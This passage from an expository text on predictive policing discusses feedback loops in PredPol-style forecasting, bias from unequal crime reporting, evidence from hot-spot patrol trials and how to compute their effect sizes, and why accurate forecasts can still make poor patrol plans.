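"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing," by Ensign and colleagues, models patrol with an urn of balls labeled A or B, for two areas. Each day a ball is drawn at random, an officer patrols that area, and another ball with the same label is added if the officer finds crime there. The chance that the next ball added is an A depends on the two crime rates and on how many balls each area already has, which reflects where the officer has been. If the crime rates are equal, A's long-run share of patrol is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends all the time in B. Ensign and colleagues wanted each area's share of patrol to match its share of crime, which would give B 52%.

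Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the discoveries. If police go to A 90% of the time, the analyst throws out 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. When the true crime rates are equal, A then adds balls in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 and B in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9, so both add them at the same rate. Ensign and colleagues tested this on two Oakland areas where estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrol to the area with more use. The uncorrected urn sent 100% there, while the corrected one settled close to 56.7%. The same filter also worked on the data going into PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm, although individual runs remained noisy.

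Ensign and colleagues stress that crime reports from the public weaken the loop but don't remove it. Their formula can be used to calculate how much remains. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, giving reports and discoveries equal weight sends 53.6% of patrol to B, barely more than the correct 52.4%. With the Oakland rates, the busier area gets about 60% instead of 56.7%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, its share rises to 78%. The runaway result is therefore a serious worry for drug offences but much less so for burglary.

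This calculation assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate, and the correction relies on a similar assumption. Ensign and colleagues accept that the correction might fail if that assumption is false. The model also leaves out deterrence, so the officer's visits never reduce crime.

### What remains when only victims' reports count

PredPol's developers answered the Oakland study by saying they didn't use drug offences or arrests to make predictions. The makers of HunchLab, another forecasting product, likewise said their crime data came from victims. Isaac disputes part of this, citing emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime. Still, if officers' discoveries never enter the data, the software can't use them to send officers back to the same street.

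Unequal reporting still distorts the forecast. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how much it matters by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia, with no police discoveries. A survey of about 10,000 residents supplied victimisation and reporting rates for 19 districts. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes, deleted the unreported ones at each district's rate, and trained an aftershock model like PredPol's on the rest. Every day for 189 days, the model chose the 50 one-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts. They repeated the simulation 50 times.

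The district of Usaquén had the most victims, 18% of residents in half a year, and the lowest reporting rate. It received only about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, received about a quarter more than it should have. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy to be listed as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime made similar errors, so replacing the algorithm wouldn't help.

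Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for unreported crime by dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This gave roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong cells, because a district's average doesn't show which of its streets had the most unreported crime. A street-level correction would need a separate survey of every small area, and reporting rates can be unstable even in a national sample, as the American robbery figures show.

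A police force can't infer from national research which neighbourhoods report least, because findings differ between studies. Isaac cites a British study in which unemployed people, people on low incomes and most non-white groups were less likely to report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which police learned of 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, against 25% to 33% for other combinations. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method for flagging areas whose reporting profiles differ from those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual profile is not an estimate of missing crime.

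### Forecasting against ordinary hot-spot maps

A chief who gives up forecasting software will probably go back to a map of past crime, which has the same gaps. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used simulations of Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with two crime-density maps, one drawn from the past month of data and the other from at least a year. Each method allocated patrols for 300 simulated days, starting in January 2019. Semsar and colleagues ran each of eight settings 20 times, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the data included public reports, which covered 40% of crimes.

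PredPol's algorithm led patrols to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and to White neighbourhoods. But its allocation across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. When the data included all crimes, PredPol's patrols mostly drifted towards White neighbourhoods, but with aggravated assaults alone they drifted towards Black ones. The Oakland result therefore doesn't show which group a forecast will disadvantage in another city, or even in the same city with different data.

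The feedback loop in the Baltimore simulation is probably stronger than a real one. Each simulated officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there that day, so three officers would detect 88% of them. Real officers supply about 6% of reports. The simulation also treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as the full set of true crimes and assumed that patrol prevented none of them. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the methods respond differently to feedback than of how fast patrols would concentrate in practice.

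### Evidence from real patrols

The Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore results all come from simulations. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) is the best source here on what happens when real officers receive PredPol's boxes. It studies an American jurisdiction with more than a million people, where police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that the software forecast in November 2019. Officers received new boxes from then on, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare old-type boxes that officers received with similar boxes that they didn't receive.

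Sending the boxes to officers reduced recorded serious crime by about 3 offences per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by a little over 0.5 per 1,000, an increase about equal to their average number. Recorded traffic incidents may also have risen, but the evidence is weak.

These effects push the forecast in opposite directions. Gunshot calls were among the software's inputs, so a patrol that generated more of them could make its box look riskier the next day. Serious crimes were also inputs, and on those the patrol made its box look safer, which should send later patrols elsewhere. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. That seems right, although Jabri had no data on where officers went and inferred their presence from the boxes they received.

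No study has followed a real department for long enough to see whether its patrols concentrate as the simulations predict. A Los Angeles trial reviewed by Semsar and colleagues compared days when software chose the patrol areas with days when analysts did, and found no significant racial difference in arrests. It didn't examine how patrol locations changed after long use. There is strong evidence that patrol changes recorded crime, but it is still unknown whether this has produced a runaway loop in any city.

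### When people stop calling

A patrol plan can also lower recorded crime without preventing any offences. Suppose officers stop so many people in East that residents lose patience with the police, and reporting falls from 40% to 36%. All 100 offences still happen, but the public reports only 36. The patrol in the earlier example, which prevented 10 offences, also led to 36 public reports. A chief who looks only at these reports can't tell the two plans apart, and either one would meet a target of reducing reported crime by 10%.

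The most-cited evidence for such a fall comes from Milwaukee, where police officers beat Frank Jude. Matthew Desmond and colleagues compared emergency calls before and after the case became news and in 2016 estimated a net loss of 22,200 calls, as Isaac recounts. Michael Zoorob replied in 2020 that the result depended on one unusual week at the end of the data, and that the fall was not statistically significant without it. An estimate that fragile should not be used as a correction factor. But the dispute concerns a single scandal, so it leaves largely open whether years of frequent stops would discourage people from calling.

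Reporting can also rise with police numbers. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, in which 10% more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. If the extra officers caused that rise, they would have to prevent about 1.5% of thefts just to keep the recorded total level. Greater trust in institutions could also raise reporting. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policies for Bolivia, makes the chance of reporting depend on that trust. It counts actual and reported crimes separately, so that a reform that encourages victims to come forward isn't mistaken for a rise in crime.

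The police can lower the recorded total themselves by discouraging complaints or recording offences as less serious than they were. Akpinar and colleagues note documented cases of officers discouraging complaints to improve their statistics. Such errors may do little harm to a forecast. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation that removed between 2% and 20% of crimes, where the model's settings changed noticeably only when a substantial share was removed. An evaluation is much more sensitive, because if officers stop recording one robbery in ten, the department appears to meet the chief's target even if just as many robberies occur.

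### Other ways to measure crime

Every count of crime has gaps, so it helps to use a second count with different gaps. This also applies to patrol trials, which mostly rely on official data.

| Measure | What it can add to police records | What it misses | How patrol could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | Crimes nobody reported | Murder, thefts from shops, crimes against visitors from outside the survey area | Very little |
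| Hospital injury data | Assault injuries that victims hide from police | Threats, robberies without injury, victims who avoid hospital | Officers may bring in more of the injured |
| Emergency calls | Incidents that police never recorded as crimes | Anything nobody calls about | Officers nearby may prompt calls or make them |
| Gunshot sensors | Gunfire nobody reports | Knives, fists, threats, and gunfire out of range | Very little |

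Victim surveys are the best check on national trends, but their results depend on the questions asked. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives a 2024 property crime rate of 138.0 per 1,000 households from the new American questionnaire, compared with 97.6 from the old one. Vandalism, which the old total left out, accounts for 10.4 of the difference, and most of the rest presumably comes from asking people differently. An analyst who compared the old figure for 2024 with the new figure for 2025 (111.2) would report a 14% rise, although the new questionnaire shows a 19% fall between those years.

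Surveys and police records can also disagree over a single year. In 2024, the survey's estimate of violent crime reported to police rose slightly, though not significantly, while the FBI's count fell by about 5%. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, attributes some of the gap to different definitions. Both sources showed declines in 2025, but of different sizes. Property crime fell 12.4% in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) and 19% in the survey. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the two sources have generally moved in similar ways over the years, so a large and lasting gap between them is worth investigating.

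A survey is close to useless for measuring crime at a single hot spot. Americans suffered 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people in 2024, so a survey of 1,000 residents would find about two. Even if the local rate were ten times as high, random variation would hide a 10% change. A survey of people who live near a station would also miss the many people robbed there who live elsewhere.

Hospital data suit the chief's goal better, because people with a stab wound usually need treatment whether or not they trust the police. The chief would need the hospital to record where each attack happened, since a patient's home address may be miles from the scene. Emergency calls have precise times and usually places, but several people may call about one fight, and Jabri found that patrol can change the number of calls. Gunshot sensors are microphones that pick up loud bangs, so they don't depend on anyone calling,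 although they can mistake fireworks for gunfire. They would be almost no use to a British force worried mainly about knives.

The chief has already decided to count only robberies and serious assaults reported by the public, which excludes crimes that officers discover themselves. To detect a change in reporting, the chief could also ask local hospitals for monthly counts of assault injuries, starting well before the AI system's plan takes effect. If recorded violence falls by 10% but the hospitals treat as many victims as before, people may have stopped calling the police, and the chief should check this before giving the plan any credit.

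## What patrol experiments show about reducing crime

The chief in the invented case has decided what to count, but still doesn't know how much violence extra patrol can prevent. Researchers have run patrol experiments since the 1970s. In randomised trials, extra police attention at hot spots lowered crime there by about 11% on average, compared with ordinary policing. Most of these trials took place in American cities and lasted months rather than years, and their results vary widely.

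### From whole beats to hot spots

The first large test suggested that patrol made no difference to crime. In 1972 and 1973, police in Kansas City, Missouri, and researchers led by George Kelling divided 15 beats into three groups of five. In the first group, officers stopped routine patrols and entered only to answer calls. They patrolled the second group as usual and the third with two to three times as many cars. Crime did not differ significantly between the groups. *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2011) describes a later trial in Newark, New Jersey, that varied foot patrol across 12 beats and also found no significant difference in recorded crime.

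A dozen beats are too few to reveal a modest effect of patrol, and the beats studied were large. Some in Newark were 16 blocks long, so an officer who left a corner wouldn't be back for some time. Many criminologists still concluded that the amount of patrol didn't matter.

Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd therefore tested much smaller places in Minneapolis. In a year-long trial, they randomly chose 55 of 110 hot spots for extra patrol. Observers spent 7,542 hours at the hot spots and saw about twice as much police presence at the treated ones, although the gap varied widely by season. Total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%, according to *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (2026), a reprint of their report. Observers also saw disorder half as often at the treated hot spots, a useful measure because it doesn't depend on anyone calling the police.

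Ratcliffe and colleagues ran a trial in the summer of 2009, when the Philadelphia police had more than 200 newly trained officers to place. They ranked 120 violent areas, each with about 1.3 miles of street, by three years of violent crime. They paired areas with adjacent ranks and randomly assigned foot patrols to one area in each pair. Pairs of officers walked the assigned areas from 10 a.m. to 2 a.m., Tuesday to Saturday, for about three months. The table shows the number of violent crimes.

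| | Three months before | During the patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 60 foot-patrol areas | 359 | 306 |
| 60 control areas | 296 | 327 |

### Turning the counts into an effect

The relative incidence rate ratio is the change in crime counts at treated places divided by the change at control places:

RIRR = (treated after ÷ treated before) ÷ (control after ÷ control before)

Suppose crime falls from 100 to 80 offences at treated places and from 100 to 95 at control places. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84, a relative fall of about 16%. Crime at the treated places alone fell 20%, but some of that would have happened without the patrol. In Philadelphia the ratio is 0.85 ÷ 1.10 = 0.77, a relative fall of 23%.

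The ratio is unreliable when the counts are small. The variance of its logarithm is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. Braga and Weisburd (2020) use this formula in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime*. For the example with 100 offences in each group, it gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 44% to a rise of 26%. Each group would need about 560 offences before the trial for a 16% fall to be statistically significant, and more in practice because crime comes in bursts.

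Philadelphia's 23% figure also depends on crime levels just before the trial. The two groups had almost identical violence over the previous three years, but by chance the treated areas had more crimes that spring, 359 compared with 296. Some of that excess would probably have disappeared anyway. When Ratcliffe and colleagues adjusted for each area's starting count, the estimated effect fell from the simple ratio's 1.5 fewer crimes per area to 0.8, and was no longer statistically significant.

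The researchers then let the estimated effect of patrol vary with each area's starting count of violent crimes. This model showed clear reductions in the 40% of areas with the most violence, those with at least six violent crimes in the previous three months, and none in the other areas. This is plausible, since the more violent areas had more crime to prevent. But the researchers added this model after exploring the data, so the threshold of six crimes is a hypothesis for other cities to test.

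### The average effect across trials

The largest review is *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It covers 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, with 78 tests of hot spots policing. Researchers reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder in 62 of the tests.

The review found an average effect of 0.13, which is "small" by a convention from psychology. It measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Cohen's d suits test scores better than crime counts because its value depends on how researchers divide up space and time. A patrol trial in St. Louis County, Missouri, had the fourth-largest effect of 60 tests by Cohen's d but only the 40th-largest by the relative incidence rate ratio, which showed a fall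 in calls of about 5%.

Braga and Weisburd therefore recalculated the results of the 53 studies (60 tests) that had published enough data. They reported an average crime reduction of 8.1% using Cohen's d and 16% using the ratio. Both calculations covered the same patrols and crimes, so the difference comes entirely from the measure.

Braga and Weisburd's 16% is slightly too high. They invert the ratio, so that numbers above 1 favour the patrol, and read their average of 1.161 as a 16% reduction. In the worked example, the inverted ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19, but crime fell by 16%, not 19%. The correct reduction for their average is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.161, or about 14%. The same formula converts Philadelphia's inverted ratio of 1.296 to the 23% reduction that Ratcliffe and colleagues reported.

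| Tests | Inverted ratio | Fall as published | Correct fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 1.161 | 16% | 14% |
| 32 randomised | 1.118 | 12% | 11% |
| 28 not randomised | 1.212 | 21% | 17% |
| Violent crime | 1.186 | 19% | 16% |
| Property crime | 1.156 | 16% | 13% |
| Drugs and disorder | 1.204 | 20% | 17% |

The randomised trials are a police force's best guide to what patrol would add. The 95% confidence interval for their average effect is a fall in crime of about 6% to about 15%, but the effect in a single city could easily be outside that range. The intervals for the three crime types overlap, so the table doesn't show that patrol works better against any one of them.

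Braga and Weisburd point out that control places still get normal policing, so these trials understate the effect of police presence. They cite a trial at public transport hot spots where the control places had no patrol and crime fell by 21% at the treated ones. Their point about deterrence is fair, but a chief deciding whether to add patrols needs the smaller figure from trials where the control places kept normal policing.

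### How long officers stay

More patrol is generally associated with less crime. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime* (Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of patrol across beats, precincts and whole jurisdictions. *Increasing police patrols over large areas* (2025), a summary by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports that doubling patrol was associated with 14% less crime. When police guarded certain blocks in Buenos Aires around the clock after a terrorist attack, vehicle thefts fell by 75%, but few forces could afford to do that at every hot spot.

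The length of each visit may matter as well as the total patrol time. In 1995 the criminologist Christopher Koper used the Minneapolis observations to study how long hot spots stayed orderly after officers left. Longer visits were followed by longer quiet periods, but staying beyond about 15 minutes seemed to add little. This pattern is known as the Koper curve, and visits of about 15 minutes are now common in patrol plans, including Medellín's. Bogotá's plan used six such visits a day, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*.

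The curve is weaker evidence for 15-minute visits than its popularity suggests. Officers chose how long to stay, and they may have left sooner when they expected trouble or when a call came in. Koper studied disorder, so the best visit length for preventing robberies or stabbings could be different. Fifteen minutes is a sensible default for the chief, but proposing 20 is not by itself a good reason to mark down an AI system's plan.

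### What officers do there

Some trials compared several activities in the same city. Problem solving means finding out why a place attracts crime and changing those conditions, for instance by improving the lighting or dealing with a badly run bar. An offender-focused approach concentrates on specific people police believe are responsible for much of the violence. The results below come from a summary by Braga and colleagues.

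| Trial | Visible patrol | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, later trial | Foot patrol: no significant change | Problem solving: no significant change; offender focus: violent crime down 42% |
| St. Louis | Patrol alone: no significant change | Patrol with officers starting their own enforcement: fewer gun assaults |
| Jacksonville | Saturation patrol: no significant change | Problem solving: street violence down 33% |
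| St. Louis County | Calls down 5% | Problem solving: calls down 7% |

Visible patrol did no better than the alternatives in any of these trials, but no alternative consistently did best. Problem solving reduced violence in Jacksonville but had no clear effect in Philadelphia. Offender-focused policing did very well in Philadelphia, but a trial of it in Port St. Lucie, Florida, found no significant change in burglary or theft from vehicles.

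The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing* reports that problem solving is more effective than extra traditional policing. The reanalysis only weakly supports this claim. When the ratios are read correctly, crime fell by about 15% with problem solving and 12% with extra policing, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69).

In a later trial, police tried to improve problem solving by involving residents. Taylor, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of community-infused problem-oriented policing in crime hot spots*, randomly assigned 102 hot spots in two mid-sized American cities to this approach or to standard patrol. The work lasted 16 months in one city and 17 in the other, ending in the summer of 2020. Neither city had a significant overall change in property or violent crime. In one city, the treated hot spots with the least crime afterwards had three times as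 much violence as their controls, probably because officers neglected the quieter places.

In one city, the heaviest period of work overlapped with the pandemic and the protests after police killed George Floyd, and officers had orders to minimise personal contact with residents. Most projects were ordinary problem solving with little community involvement. The other city's 30 treated hot spots had averaged only half a violent crime a month each, about 180 a year in total, too few to detect an 11% fall reliably. The trial shows that a force can adopt this method and get no visible benefit, but not that the method fails when officers carry it out properly.

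"Visible patrol" can also involve a lot of enforcement. In Philadelphia's 2009 trial, pedestrian stops in the foot-patrol areas rose by 64%, from 7,366 to 12,103, while stops in the control areas hardly changed. That is roughly 90 extra stops for each violent crime prevented, after subtracting crimes that apparently moved nearby. Ratcliffe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stops or the officers' presence reduced the violence. The chief has capped stops at last year's number, so he or she couldn't copy these patrols in full, and a version with fewer stops might not work as well.

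### Whether crime moves elsewhere

Displacement means crime moving to other places, times or offence types because of police activity. The opposite, diffusion of benefits, is a fall in crime in nearby areas that got no extra patrol. This may happen because offenders do not know exactly where the patrols end, or because they leave their weapons at home for the whole evening.

Researchers usually check whether crime moved nearby or also fell there by counting crime in a buffer of a block or two around each treated place. In Philadelphia, violent crime in the buffers rose from 320 to 391. Based on the trend in the control areas, the researchers expected about 354, so they counted the other 37 crimes as displaced. They subtracted these from the 90 prevented in the patrolled areas, leaving a net reduction of 53. In other trials, crime also fell in the surrounding areas. In Jersey City, police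 targeted one prostitution site and one drug market in a study designed to detect displacement. Crime fell by 45% and 58% at the two sites and also fell nearby, and offenders interviewed after arrest confirmed that they hadn't just moved a short distance away.

Braga and Weisburd averaged 26 tests that measured nearby crime. Their ratio, read correctly, means that crime near treated hot spots fell by about 6% relative to crime near control hot spots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). This is decent evidence that large amounts of crime don't usually move to the next block. It provides little evidence about whether crime moves a mile away, and 32 of the 78 tests in the Campbell review didn't measure displacement or diffusion.

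A trial overstates the benefit of patrol if crime moves from treated hot spots to control hot spots. Suppose each group starts with 100 offences, and patrol moves 10 from the treated group to the control group without preventing any. The treated count falls to 90 and the control count rises to 110. The ratio of 90 to 110 is 0.82, so patrol appears to have reduced crime by 18%.

*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2016 experiment on 1,919 streets in Bogotá, run with the city. For eight months, police increased patrol on 756 of the streets from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The city also improved lighting or cleared rubbish on some streets, including 75 of those with extra patrol. Recorded crime fell by 13% on the streets with extra patrol, close to the average in other trials, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the possibility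 that the patrols had no effect.

The researchers then examined about 52,000 streets within 250 metres of a patrolled one. Over the eight months, these streets averaged 0.017 more crimes each than streets further away, or one extra crime for every 59 streets. That adds up to 872 extra crimes, compared with 74 prevented on the patrolled streets. A trial with a few dozen hot spots could not detect such a small change per street.

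Neighbouring streets tend to be near the same patrols, so 52,000 streets provide much less independent information than 52,000 unrelated streets would. To allow for this, Blattman and colleagues repeated the random selection many times on a computer and found that chance alone produced an effect as large as the one they observed about 11% of the time. Standard methods would have made the displacement look larger and highly significant.

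Property crime accounted for the increase. For the patrols and city services combined, the researchers estimated 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes across the city. Neither change was statistically significant, though the difference between them was close to significant (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that people who steal for money will try another street, whereas a drunk person who misses the chance to fight will probably go home. If so, the program would better suit a chief whose main goal is to reduce violence.

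The displacement estimate is hard to believe. It implies that the patrols moved about 12 crimes for each one they prevented, but displaced crimes shouldn't outnumber the crimes that disappeared from the patrolled streets. The extra patrol time came from other streets in the same police areas, but each lost only about a minute a day. The estimate also depends on the method. When the researchers counted how many patrolled streets lay within 250 metres, instead of whether any did, the apparent displacement became a slight fall in crime (p = 0.96). Most of the 872 crimes are probably statistical noise.

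Blattman and colleagues' claim that the two programmes together did not reduce Bogotá's total crime by more than 2% to 3% is better supported. In the final version, published under the same title, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) put the limit at 2%. But the patrolled streets had only about 1.4% of the city's recorded crime, so the total would have fallen by less than 2% even if patrols had prevented every crime on them. The result therefore rules out a large diffusion of benefits across Bogotá, but it does not show whether the patrols reduced crime on the streets where officers went.

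The same researchers criticise the earlier consensus on diffusion. In one earlier meta-analysis, 8 of 13 estimates of nearby effects had p-values below 0.001, which is implausibly precise for studies that typically treated fewer than 30 places. The researchers want policymakers to treat the direction of these effects as uncertain. Braga and Weisburd's reanalysis partly answers the objection, because only 3 of its 26 estimates are that precise, but its 60 main tests don't include Bogotá. Ratcliffe and colleagues add that displacement can be useful, because offenders may move to places that suit them less and commit fewer crimes there. The evidence so far supports expecting little displacement of violence over short distances, while still checking for it.

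### What the trials leave out

No study in the Campbell review followed hot spots for more than a year, according to the College of Policing. Some effects fade sooner. A foot-patrol project in Kansas City significantly reduced violence in its first 30 days but not over the whole study. Drug calls around Pittsburgh bars fell while police raided the bars, but the improvement largely disappeared when the raids stopped.

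Wheeler (2021), in *Incoherence in policy preferences for gun violence reduction*, accepts that the long-term benefits are unproven. But he argues that if the alternative is to do nothing, a force shouldn't turn down a short-term fall of about 10% at hot spots just because it might not last. This argument is right for a force with no better option. It is less helpful for choosing between extra patrol and, say, redesigning a dangerous car park, which might cost more at first but last for decades.

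Another weakness is how these studies measure crime. To qualify for the Campbell review, a study had to use official data such as crime reports, emergency calls or arrests, and patrol can change all of these without changing crime. Few other trials have checked for this, but researchers in Bogotá surveyed about 24,000 people and found that residents of patrolled streets were no more or less willing to report a future crime than residents of control streets. Changes in reporting therefore probably don't explain the Bogotá results.

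Official measures can also conflict. In a trial at London bus stops, drivers reported 37% fewer incidents during patrols, while crimes reported by victims rose by 25%, although neither change was significant at the usual 5% level. In the West Midlands, patrolled hot spots had 14% fewer street crimes and calls about antisocial behaviour than the controls, but their score on the Cambridge harm index went up. A force could call the West Midlands patrols a success if its goal was fewer incidents, but not if its goal was less serious harm. Most trials report only counts, so their average is of little use for assessing a goal that weights crimes by harm.

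Publication bias could inflate the average if researchers write up successful trials and abandon the others. Braga and colleagues reduced this risk by asking 146 experts about missing studies and by including work from outside academic journals (29 of their 65 studies), but they couldn't include trials that nobody wrote up. Braga and Weisburd also ran several of the trials they reviewed, so independent checks are useful. One such check, an unpublished 2020 meta-analysis of 19 randomised trials, used stricter rules and found an average Cohen's d of about 0.05, roughly half the 0.096 that Braga and Weisburd found for randomised tests. The effect was still statistically significant, so hot spots policing probably does reduce crime, but the true average could be lower than 11%.

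Of the 65 studies, 51 took place in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. Results from other countries are mixed. Murders and shootings fell in Trinidad and Tobago, robberies in Stockholm didn't change significantly, and a trial in Medellín found small direct effects and no clear benefit nearby. A British police chief can reasonably assume that police presence deters crime at hot spots, but assuming the same size of effect is riskier, because four British studies are too few to show whether it holds.

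### From hot spots to a whole city

Chiefs usually promise to reduce crime across a city, but the trials measure crime at hot spots. If the patrolled places have a share s of the city's crime, and crime there falls by a fraction f, the city's total falls by s × f, assuming that no crime moves elsewhere and no benefit spreads to other places. In Bogotá, 2% of streets had 25% of all crime, according to slides presented at the National Academies. Reducing crime by 11% on all those streets would reduce the city's total by less than 3%.

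A trial within one city can't directly test whether hot spots policing has a city-wide effect on crime. As the simulation study *Can Hot Spots Policing Reduce Crime in Urban Areas* points out, the treated and control hot spots are in the same city, so any city-wide effect reaches both. Researchers would have to compare whole cities or large parts of them.

Weisburd and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of patrol over larger areas. One method of combining the results gave a statistically significant 9% fall in crime, and the other gave a 6% fall that was not significant. Property crime fell by 18% and violent crime by 11%. Drug and disorder offences rose by 23%, though not significantly, perhaps because officers discovered more of them. Crime fell by 12% when police increased patrol across single beats and by 7% when they increased it across larger areas, but this difference could be due to chance.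 Most of the studies tested extra patrol over a wide area, so they can't show what happens when a force concentrates the officers it already has.

Recent results from Texas are more encouraging. Tregle, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *More than meets the eye*, analysed seven years of violent crime in three large cities, one of which adopted hot spots policing for two years. They estimated each city's trend and looked for a break when the policy began. At that point, violent crime fell substantially in the city that adopted the policy compared with the other two. Gibbons identifies that city as Dallas in *Targeting 'micro areas' through hotspot policing can reduce crime city-wide*.

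One treated city is weak evidence, because anything else that changed in Dallas at the same time would look like an effect of the patrols. The hot spots work was also only part of a wider plan against violence. *Hot spots policing as part of a city-wide violent crime reduction strategy*, an earlier evaluation by Smith, Tillyer and Tregle, found that violent crime fell by 11% on average in the targeted places. Unless the benefits spread well beyond those places, patrol there must have reduced the city's total by less than 11%. The rest of any large city-wide fall would have to come from other parts of the plan or from unrelated events.

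The same arithmetic applies to the chief's target of 10% less serious violence. If serious violence fell by 11% in the 20 cells that the AI system chose, those cells would need to contain 91% of the city's serious violence to meet the target. With a 23% fall, as in Philadelphia before subtracting displacement, they would still need to contain 43%. If they contain 30%, the chief should expect an 11% fall there to reduce serious violence city-wide by about 3%, and would need other measures to achieve the remaining 7 percentage points.

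## Why accurate crime forecasts can make poor patrol plans

The AI system in the invented case chose the 20 map cells with the most forecast crime, but the chief needs to know how much crime or harm an hour of patrol would prevent in each cell. Software can correctly predict where crime will happen and still send officers to places where they can do little about it.

Suppose an analyst expects 10 crimes a week in a shopping arcade and 6 a week outside a row of bars. An hour of patrol a day would prevent 5% of the crimes in the arcade, perhaps because most are thefts inside shops, where a passing officer wouldn't see them. The same patrol would prevent 20% of the crimes outside the bars. It would therefore prevent 0.5 crimes a week in the arcade and 1.2 outside the bars, so a good plan would put the bars first even though the forecast is higher for the arcade.

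The benefit of patrol per officer-hour is:

b = w × λ × e ÷ h

Here λ is the number of crimes expected without the extra patrol, e is the fraction of them that the patrol would prevent, w is the average harm of each crime, and h is the number of officer-hours. If w is 1 for every crime, seven officer-hours a week prevent 0.07 crimes per hour in the arcade and 0.17 outside the bars. Forecasting software estimates only λ, and the forecast was already right, so a better estimate wouldn't put the bars first.

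If patrol prevented the same fraction of crime everywhere, ranking places by λ would also rank them by crimes prevented. In the example, the bars come first only because the fraction of crime patrol prevents there is more than 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times the fraction it prevents at the place with the higher forecast. Expected crime is therefore a reasonable starting point, and planners can use it to rule out places with almost nothing to prevent. It is less useful for choosing among the top few cells, because their forecasts may be so similar that modest differences in e can reverse their order. The best choice also changes as officers add hours, since the fifth hour at a place probably prevents less crime than the first.

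### How the aftershock model works

PredPol's aftershock model shows what a forecast contains. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, a county in south-east England. It divides an area into cells 150 metres square. The expected rate of crime in cell n at time t is:

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

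In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the fraction of crime prevented. The background rate, μ_n, stays fixed. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the cell, which happened at time t_i. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly, and ω controls how quickly the boost fades.

Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. The cell had one burglary yesterday and another ten days ago. Yesterday's burglary adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or 0.018, and the older one adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−1), or 0.007. The total is about 0.045 crimes a day, so the cell ranks above another with a background rate of 0.04 and no recent crime. If both cells stay quiet for a week, the rate in the burgled cell falls to about 0.033 and it ranks below the other.

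Nobody can observe which crimes are aftershocks, so the software estimates this. It starts with a guess at the three parameters and calculates the probability that each past crime was a background crime or an aftershock of a particular earlier crime. In the example, a new burglary today would count as 44% background, 40% aftershock of yesterday's burglary and 16% aftershock of the older one. The software then recalculates μ from the background shares, θ from the proportion of crimes that were aftershocks, and ω from the average delay. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In the trials, it did this every morning with the previous 365 days of crime reports and marked the 20 highest-ranked cells for each shift.

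The formula has no term for patrol, as Mohler and colleagues acknowledge. The model therefore can't distinguish a naturally quiet cell from one that officers keep quiet, or estimate what fraction of crime patrol would prevent.

### What accuracy scores measure

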